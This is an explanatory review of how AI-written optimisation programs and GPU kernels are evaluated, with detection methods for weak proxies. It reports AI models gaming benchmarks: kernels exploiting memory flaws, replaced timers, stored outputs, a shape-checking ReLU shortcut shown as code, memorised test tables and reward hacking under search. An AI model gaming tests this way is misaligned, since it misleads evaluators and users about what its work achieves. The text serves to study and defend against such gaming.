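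Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik (2026) measured how well a quickly computed score predicts later results in *HELIX*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite the placement code of OpenROAD, an open-source chip-design program. Placement decides where each component goes, and the search scored it mainly by estimated wire length. For each group of connected pins, the estimate is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around them. For four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the estimate is 2, but connecting them with horizontal and vertical wires takes a length of at least 3.

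The score of a candidate program on one design was

$$f = \frac{W_{\text{base}}}{W} - 0.5\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{t}{t_{\text{base}}} - \gamma\right) - p,$$

where $W$ is the estimated wire length, $t$ is the running time and "base" marks the values for the original code. The tolerance $\gamma$ allows some slowdown, and the penalty $p$ is 100 if the program fails and 0 otherwise. Kahng and colleagues averaged this score over three designs during the search. They then ran the rest of the design process on six designs in two manufacturing technologies, which made 12 test cases.

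The proxy worked well for wire length. Estimated wire length fell by 4.5% on average and routed wire length by 5.6%, and neither increased in any of the 12 cases. Timing was less predictable. The last two columns below give the total lateness of signals that miss their deadlines, which the score did not include.

| Design and technology | Estimated wire length | Routed wire length | Total lateness before (ns) | Total lateness after (ns) |
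|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibex, NanGate45 | −1% | −2% | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| ibex, ASAP7 | −2% | −1% | 5.4 | 18.4 |
| aes, NanGate45 | −8% | −6% | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| jpeg, ASAP7 | −6% | −23% | 19.9 | 5.8 |
| swerv, ASAP7 | −2% | −1% | 83.4 | 0.4 |

Total lateness rose in the first three cases and fell in the other nine. On ibex, the new code moved components on timing-critical paths, and OpenROAD then inserted nine signal-boosting buffers there instead of six. An evaluator who saw only the wire length would have counted ibex as a small success. The jpeg result shows that a proxy can also understate a gain.

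### Speed tests on GPU kernels

A program can run faster by skipping work it is supposed to do, so benchmarks combine timing with a correctness test, and a flaw in either can produce a misleadingly high score. Many of the documented cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a computation such as a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The KernelBench benchmark has 250 tasks. In each one, a model receives code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster version that gives the same results on random inputs.

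An early case is the "AI CUDA Engineer", which the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The system combined language models with evolutionary search. Sakana AI reported that it had sped up 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of at least 50 times on some operations. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The flaw let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said that it had tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper. It said only that the problem had occurred in "a number of cases".

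Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a memory flaw can raise the score without a better solution. The generated kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads the output from memory that already holds the right answer, so the kernel passes the test and takes almost no time.

Newer models have exploited the test inputs instead. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote five programs per task without feedback, and the score used the fastest one that passed the correctness test. This rule favours exploits, because a program that skips the work is likely to be the fastest of the five.

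One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The standard test draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so the right output is always identical to the input. In outline, GPT-5.5's program did this:

```python
if x.shape == test_shape:
    return x
return real_relu(x)
```

The code scored a 374-fold speed-up. Tests with different input sizes would not have caught it, because it computes ReLU correctly for any other size. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept the sizes the same and multiplied the input values by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed most of the failures.

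A single such result can raise a benchmark average. Replacing a speed-up of 1 with one of 374 raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%. On the 100 simplest tasks, the extra tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17.

The benchmark's baseline also inflated the scores. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with TF32, a common hardware acceleration, switched off, so a kernel that only switched it on looked like an improvement. With TF32 enabled in the baseline and the extra tests in place, GPT-5.5's average over all tasks fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, and the extra tests alone affected 11.6%. The extra tests also catch ordinary numerical errors, such as overflow on large inputs, so the 11.6% is not a count of exploits.

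Few clear exploits remained after these changes. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. A manual check confirmed that four of the six were exploits, or 0.9% of the 453. The true number could be higher, because the manual check covered only kernels that both models had flagged.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found more exploits in another kernel benchmark, where AI agents submitted the programs. Checks during execution, together with a language model's review of the code, led to the rejection of 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. These were the most common types:

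| Type | What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computed with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changed timer | Replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Ran the computation where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored output | Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

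Changing the timer is an exploit under almost any definition. Lower precision is harder to classify, because many users would accept a small loss of accuracy for more speed. *KernelBench-Verified* treats TF32, itself a form of reduced precision, as normal practice. Whether lower precision, the most common type in the table, is cheating therefore depends on the accuracy the task requires.

### Improvements that do not carry over

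An evaluator can also check whether two scores diverge, without classifying the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints an earlier study of this kind, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). In that study, three models improved programs over 100 steps with access only to a public score. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but a private score, which was closer to real use, did not.

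For 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. By this definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were reward hacking. For the other ten tasks, which came from ALE-Bench, the public score covered a limited set of instances and the private score covered the full hidden set. The reward hacking rate on these tasks was 46.8%.

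These rates are much higher than those in the kernel audits because the study defines reward hacking more broadly. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time and a new kernel doubles its speed. Total training time falls by only 1%, so a small measurement error could make the private score look unchanged. The study would then count a legitimate speedup as reward hacking. It also counts kernels that fail in the private evaluation, whatever the reason.

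The ALE-Bench result is more relevant to optimisation programs. Although the benchmark scores solution quality, almost half of the optimisations improved results on the public instances but not on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this as overfitting. It can happen without any exploit, for example if a model tunes the constants in a search to suit a handful of inputs.

The rates for the basic method, without any countermeasure, varied by model:

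| Model | Kernel tasks | ALE-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The last column is a weak basis for ranking the models because it covers only ten ALE-Bench tasks, with three trials per task. Gemini-3-Pro's rate has a reported uncertainty of ±19 percentage points.

On the kernel tasks, longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks with public success and the share with private success, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements, and that later steps increasingly select programs that do well only on the public test.

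Better models and agents may reduce the problem. In the main experiments of *SpecBench*, agents built software such as databases and compilers. Nearly all of them passed the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on hidden tests that combined several features. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* followed a series of agents, each selected for a higher grade on other tasks, and found that reward hacking on 38 kernel tests declined along the series. The experiment could not identify which changes to the agents caused the decline.

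### Ranking the same programs by different objectives

Ranking the same programs by several objectives can reveal the weaknesses of an objective that is only a proxy. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra did this for 414 solvers that GPT-5.2 helped design. The solvers tackle 3-SAT, in which a program assigns true or false to many variables so that they satisfy every condition in a long list, with three variables in each condition. The researchers wanted solvers that stay fast on large instances, but testing on large instances takes a lot of computation.

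Their original objective, written by a person, therefore fitted curves to the number of steps a solver needed on smaller instances and extrapolated to predict the number for 2,000 variables. It ranked solver 247 second and solver 340 sixth, even though solver 247 had been tested only up to 320 variables and solver 340 had solved instances with 1,810. Solver 247 ranked high because its results on small instances fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly.

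The researchers then combined 42 objectives, most of them written by the language model. Each objective $i$ gives solver $j$ a rank $R_{ij}$, starting at 0 for the best. With $n$ solvers, the combined score is

$$C_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_{ij}}{n-1},$$

where lower is better. The weight $w_i$ is larger if an objective's ranking agrees with those of the other objectives, and smaller if the objective is old. The combined ranking put solver 247 in 172nd place.

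A flawed objective can still guide a search to good programs. In further experiments, the researchers started new searches from the same solver and measured the largest instance size at which a solver solved more than half of 100 instances within a step limit. The starting solver reached 453 variables.

| Objective used in the search | New solvers | Largest size reached |
|---|---|---|
| Combined objectives | 166 | 1,280 |
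| Original objective, run 1 | 166 | 2,560 |
| Original objective, run 2 | 166 | 640 |
| Share of instances solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 |

The original objective produced both the best and the second-worst result in this table, so two runs are too few to tell whether it is better or worse than the combination. Its first run also found the solver with the lowest median step count at 2,560 variables. That solver took about 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for solver 340, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

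The score in the last row is the closest to a pass rate, and the search that used it made no progress on the largest size reached. Once a solver handles the instances with 320 variables, its score cannot rise further, so a better solver would get the same score.

Objectives still need to be checked against the real goal after they are combined. A group of 23 closely related objectives held 74% of the weight in the combined ranking. If those objectives share an error, their agreement gives the error more influence.

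## How evaluators can detect the problem and keep the better program

If the objective is a sound measure of what the user wants, an evaluator can detect an overcorrection by comparing objective values. The comparison must run both programs on the same instances and include a trivial program as a baseline. The recorded values also help the refinement loop keep a good program when a later attempt is worse.

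### A detection procedure

The procedure uses the verifier and the objective that a benchmark already has, plus one short program that the evaluator writes.

1. For every attempt and every instance, record the outcome (valid, invalid, crash or timeout), the cost of any valid solution and the running time.
2. Compare the costs of two attempts only on the instances that both solved.
3. Run a hand-written trivial program on every instance. Its cost is the floor, meaning the quality that a program reaches without searching.
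4. Run a reference solver, or calculate a lower bound on the cost, to get a ceiling.
5. Flag an attempt if its yield rises while its cost on the shared instances gets worse, or if its cost equals the floor.
6. Read the code change behind each flag.
7. Repeat the comparison on larger instances that the model has not seen.

For step 2, let $S$ be the set of instances that both attempts solved. The average cost ratio is

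$$R = \left(\prod_{i \in S} \frac{c_i^{\text{new}}}{c_i^{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/|S|},$$

and a value above 1 means that the new program is worse. This is a geometric mean, so doubling the cost of one instance and halving that of another gives exactly 1. An ordinary average would give 1.25.

Steps 3 and 4 show how much of the possible improvement a program achieves on an instance:

$$g = \frac{c_{\text{trivial}} - c}{c_{\text{trivial}} - c_{\text{ref}}}.$$

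The trivial program has a $g$ of 0 and the reference has a $g$ of 1. This makes $g$ easier to interpret than the quality score, because a program can reach a quality of 0.5 without any search in two-machine scheduling but needs a real algorithm to do so in vehicle routing.

The following table applies the procedure to the copying program. All the numbers are invented. The copy uses one lookup table per gate.

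| Circuit (invented) | Gates | Tables, attempt 1 | Tables, attempt 2 | Tables, trivial program | Tables, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 36 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| C | 450 | 100 | 450 | 450 | 90 |
| D | 3,000 | Timeout | 3,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| E | 8,000 | Timeout | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |

Yield rises from 0.6 to 1, but on the three shared circuits attempt 2 uses 3, 4 and 4.5 times as many tables as attempt 1, so $R$ is about 3.8. Attempt 1 has a $g$ of at least 0.95 on each of these three circuits, while attempt 2 has a $g$ of 0 on all five. Both conditions in step 5 therefore flag attempt 2.

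The two conditions cover different cases. If attempt 1 had timed out on every circuit, the attempts would share no solved instances, and only the floor would detect the copy. A loss on every shared instance is less likely to be chance when there are more of them. If two programs are equally likely to win on any circuit, the new one loses on all three shared circuits with a probability of 1 in 8. With 14 shared circuits, the number that GPT-o4-mini-high's first benchmark program solved, the probability falls to 1 in 16,384.

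When reading the code, the evaluator should check whether the new program still contains the search and under what conditions it runs. Running time gives a first clue, since a program that finishes in a few milliseconds of a ten-second limit has hardly searched. Some programs choose their method by instance size:

```python
if num_gates > 2000:
    copy(input_file, output_file)
else:
    search(input_file, output_file)
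```

On small demonstration circuits, this program looks like a normal search. Only the larger circuits in step 7 show that its cost there equals the floor. The program keeps the good mappings for small circuits and returns something for the others, so it isn't necessarily an overcorrection. But it needs a better method for large circuits, and a single average might not show this need.

The larger instances stop being a fair test if the evaluator also uses them to choose between programs, because the best score among ten programs on a few instances is partly luck. Li avoided this by using three sets of data. Li gave the model diagnostics from the first set, used the second to decide whether to keep a change, and used the third once for the final result. An evaluator of optimisation programs can divide the instances in the same way.

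### False alarms and missed cases

A program can match the floor because the trivial solution is the best one, as in bin packing when every item is larger than half a bin. A lower bound identifies these cases. In circuit mapping, each table turns at most six signals into one, so it reduces the number of signals by at most five. A circuit with one output that depends on $n$ inputs therefore needs at least $(n-1)/5$ tables. For a chain of two six-input gates with 11 inputs in total, the bound is two tables and the copy uses two, so no program can improve on it. The evaluator should leave such instances out of the floor comparison, and $g$ is undefined for them anyway.

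A higher yield can also be worth a slightly worse cost, as with the limit on cuts in attempt 3. A flag is a reason to read the code, but the evaluator still has to decide how much extra cost is acceptable.

The floor check can miss a program that makes only a trivial improvement. For example, a program that copies its input and deletes unused gates would beat the plain copy without searching for good cuts. It is safer to flag any program with a $g$ close to 0, or to add such simple clean-up steps to the trivial program.

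When the reference solution is weak, a poor solution can score at the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues found weak references in the literature on facility location, where a program decides which facilities to open and which customers each one serves. On their hard instances, all the best published solutions they found were worse than those of Gurobi, a commercial solver, so they ran Gurobi for two hours per instance to get better references. With the old references, a program could have received a perfect capped quality score for a solution that Gurobi easily beats.

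Averages can hide failures on some instances. One of Feng and colleagues' tasks is to find the smallest set of vertices in a graph such that every other vertex is linked to at least one of them. On 20 easier graphs, a program found by the evolutionary method FunSearch had an average gap of 42% to the best known solutions, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. That is almost the largest spread possible with this average. Gaps of about 3% on 12 graphs and close to 100% on the other eight would fit these figures. A gap near 100% means either a failure or a nearly worthless solution. The set of all vertices is always valid, so comparing the gap with that of a trivial program that returns every vertex would help to tell the two apart. Listing the worst instances next to the average would also reveal the problem.

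### Keep the best program and return to it

The loop in *HeuriGym* always builds on the previous attempt, even if an earlier one was better. Feng and colleagues' version of the plain loop, which they call Self-Refine, instead prompts the model in each of 64 rounds with the best program so far and its results on a development set. The best program overall goes on to the final test. A copying program could then waste one round, but it would not become the starting point for the next.

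This only works if the score ranks the programs correctly. In the invented example, the copy has the higher yield, but the search has the higher Quality-Yield Index (QYI), at 0.73 compared with 0.39. A trivial program can also get the higher QYI on problems where it does fairly well. A stricter rule would replace the current best program only if the new one has at least the same yield and an $R$ of 1 or less. If one program is better on yield and the other on cost, the loop can keep both and prompt the model to combine them. A user who needs solutions instead of a reusable program can keep the lowest-cost valid solution to each instance from any attempt.

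*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for simple selection. Its loop keeps one program, asks the model for one new version and retains the better of the two. The researchers compared the loop with six other methods, some with more elaborate search strategies, using three models and two collections of functions to optimise. It had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of model and collection. However, the loop also started from established algorithms, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from the selection rule.

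They also found that example code and the strategy instructions that came with it influenced a model's code more than any other part of the prompt. This is another reason to put the best program into the next prompt, although GPT-o4-mini-high returned to a real search after the copy.

### MappingEvolve

*MappingEvolve* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a loop with rollback to circuit mapping. Its mapper covers a circuit with ready-made gates from a library instead of lookup tables, and the objective combines total area with the delay of the slowest path. The model may change only marked parts of three functions in mockturtle, an open-source mapping library, so it cannot replace the whole mapper with a copying program.

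Each new version has to compile, and the tool ABC checks that the mapped circuits compute the same outputs as the originals. The loop then scores the version against the original mapper:

$$S = 0.5\,\frac{A - A'}{A} + 0.5\,\frac{D - D'}{D},$$

where $A$ and $D$ are the original area and delay, and $A'$ and $D'$ are the new ones. A version that is 10% worse on both has a score of −0.1, which is the lowest score the loop normally accepts. If a version scores lower, the loop restores the previous code. This tolerance lets the search pass through slightly worse versions. Small losses cannot build up through this rule, because every comparison is with the original mapper. But a version with a score of −0.05 could still replace one with 0.2, so the user needs a separate record of the best version.

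The one exception to the rollback is that the loop accepts a version if its delay improvement is at least 80% of the best so far. Read literally, this rule would accept any increase in area, so an evaluator who copies it should add a limit on area.

During the search, the loop tested each version on 11 circuits. The best scores were 0.30 with GPT-5, 0.23 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 with Qwen3-Max. Fu and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, with DeepSeek-V3 on each of the three functions separately. Its best score was 0.02, from a version that produced a wrong circuit in one of the 11 cases. They attribute the difference to their planning step, in which a model chooses which function to change and the aim of the change. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of planning, because MappingEvolve could also combine changes to all three functions.

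The gains shrank on 20 other circuits. The DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 versions both reduced average area by 7.9% compared with mockturtle, but they increased delay by 6.5% and 4.5% respectively. These averages give $S$ scores of roughly 0.007 and 0.017, far below the 0.23 and 0.30 on the circuits used in the search. Fu and colleagues report an improvement of 46.6% to 96.0% in the overall score, but these large percentages come from small differences. Measured against ABC, mockturtle scored 0.017 and the new versions scored 0.026 and 0.034.

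Comparing results circuit by circuit also reveals one bad case that the averages hide. The GPT-5 version reduced area on 19 of the 20 circuits, but on a circuit that computes square roots it increased area by 7% and delay by 15% compared with mockturtle.

### Feedback that includes costs

In HeuriGym's feedback, a timeout comes without a cost. The loop can fill this gap by listing the best earlier result and the trivial program's result next to every outcome. For attempt 2 in the invented example, the feedback could look like this:

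```
Circuit A: valid, 120 tables (attempt 1: 40, trivial: 120)
Circuit D: valid, 3000 tables (attempt 1: timeout, trivial: 3000)
```

The first line shows that the repair lost a good mapping. In its guidance after a timeout, the evaluator should ask for a repair that keeps the costs on the circuits already solved. None of the circuit-mapping experiments has tested whether such feedback prevents overcorrections.

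### Programs that improve until the deadline

A program can avoid most timeouts by saving a valid solution early and replacing it whenever it finds a better one. Feng and colleagues build this into their prompt. The starter code tells the model to produce a series of solutions, each better than the last, with Python's `yield` keyword. In outline, such a program looks like this:

```python
def solve(instance):
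    best = trivial_solution(instance)
    yield best
    while True:
        candidate = improve(best)
        if cost(candidate) < cost(best):
            best = candidate
            yield best
```

When time runs out, the test harness uses the last solution it received. The trivial solution is a useful fallback because the program keeps searching after saving it.

For circuit mapping, the program could write the copy first and then run the search with a limit of 4 cuts per gate, then 8, then 16 and so on, saving the mapping with the fewest tables so far. Doubling the limit can quadruple the number of unions per gate. If every doubling does, all the earlier rounds together take at most a third as long as the latest one. The program adapts to each circuit without the fixed size categories of attempt 5, and it loses only the unfinished round if it times out.

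Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this approach can produce valid solutions even on very large instances. They tested programs from three language-model methods on 16 sets of instances, including routes through up to 10 million cities, with an hour per instance. These programs have results marked as timeouts or memory failures on only one set, the hard version of a problem about placing facilities with limited capacity. But the researchers did not compare them with programs that return a single solution at the end, so the effect of the instruction is unknown. The solutions were also not always good, with average gaps between 32% and 38% on the hard instances of the travelling salesman problem.

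With this design, almost every program will have full yield on any problem with a trivial solution, so the evaluator has to rely on cost.

Huang and colleagues score the whole run instead of only the final solution. They set several target values, calculate the share of targets that the program has reached at each point in time, and average these shares. For the six-input AND circuit, an evaluator could set a limit of ten seconds, targets of five, three and one table, and a check every two seconds. A program that saves the five-table copy at once and finds the one-table mapping after seven seconds reaches a third of the targets at the first three checks and all of them at the last two, so it scores 0.6. A program that saves only the copy scores 0.33. A search that writes only the one-table mapping scores 0.4 if it finishes after seven seconds and 0 if it needs 11.

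### Leaving the search to a proven solver

The model can also describe the problem and let an established solver do the search, as *Formalize, Don't Optimize* recommends. In that study, OR-Tools programs gave more reliable answers than plain Python programs. The difference was clearest for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 84% correct using OR-Tools and 61% using plain Python under the plain prompt.

An evaluator must still check that the program uses the solver. In the study, models sometimes added a fallback that sent hard instances to a hand-written Python loop, so the researchers forbade this in the prompt. They also banned internal time limits, but a user with a deadline may need the program to stop the solver shortly beforehand and save the best solution found.

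HeuriGym did not allow this approach. Its programs could use only the Python standard library and three packages for numbers, graphs and tables. One program written by Gemini-2.5-Flash crashed because it tried to load OR-Tools.

Feng and colleagues' results show how strong general solvers can be. On hard facility location instances with 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers, Gurobi had an average gap of 0.01%, while the best of the three language-model methods had 7.4%. This comparison favours Gurobi because it also produced the reference solutions. On hard vehicle routing instances, a program from FunSearch had a gap of 6.5%, slightly smaller than the 6.7% for HGS, a specialised solver. A model-written search can be worth testing, particularly if no exact solver can handle instances of the required size.

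If the model adds a shortcut to a solver program, such as a bound that excludes part of the search space, the evaluator should test the shortcut separately:

1. Choose instances small enough for the solver to find and prove the best solution.
2. Solve them with the shortcut and without it.
3. Reject the shortcut if the best cost changes or a solution disappears.
4. Measure the running time of the shortcuts that remain on larger instances.

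This test would have helped with the printing problem, where it was unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex's bound had caused the drop in accuracy. Passing on small instances does not prove that a shortcut is correct, so it is safer to run the original version alongside the faster one.

### Several programs per round

Evaluators can also have the model write more than one program per round, so that a single overcorrection does not determine the next step. Chen and colleagues tried this with Gemini-2.5-Pro. They kept the total at ten programs per problem, gave the model feedback on every program from each round, and selected the best program at the end.

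| Schedule | Instances solved (of 218) | Yield | Quality | QYI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per round, ten rounds | 141 | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.617 |
| Two programs per round, five rounds | 124 | 0.569 | 0.770 | 0.616 |

With more programs per round, quality rose by 0.10, but the selected programs solved 17 fewer instances and the QYI hardly changed. The paper concludes that more programs per round lead to better solutions. However, the averages cover different instances, so part of the rise could have the same cause as in the temperature experiment, where solving a few instances of a previously failed problem can lift the average. Comparing quality on the instances solved in both settings would show whether the solutions improved.

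Li found no benefit from parallel proposals when tuning machine-learning models. Several agents worked on different parts of the search space in each round, and the method kept the best proposal. The more elaborate variants needed two to three times as many evaluations as the simple loop.

### Evolutionary frameworks

Evolutionary frameworks keep a population of programs and create new ones from the better members. In the HeuriGym experiment, each framework ran for ten rounds with a population of ten but did worse than the plain loop.

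| Method | Instances solved by any program (of 218) | QYI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 142 | 0.617 |
| HSEvo | 109 | 0.449 |
| EoH | 108 | 0.449 |
| ReEvo | 104 | 0.449 |

Chen and colleagues report that, without error messages in their prompts, the frameworks kept patching the same flawed first program. The frameworks were also designed for functions of fewer than 20 lines, while HeuriGym usually requires more than 300. Larger populations were not an option because, for most problems, the programs no longer fitted into the prompt. These results therefore provide little evidence about evolutionary search with full feedback.

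Feng and colleagues' results are more favourable to ReEvo. Its average gap over their eight problems was 13.3%, compared with 15.1% for Self-Refine and 20.4% for FunSearch. But Self-Refine had the smaller gap on 10 of the 16 sets of instances, and most of ReEvo's advantage came from facility location. Without that problem, the averages are 13.3% for ReEvo and 13.6% for Self-Refine, so in this comparison Self-Refine's simple loop, which returns to its best program, did about as well as ReEvo's evolutionary method.
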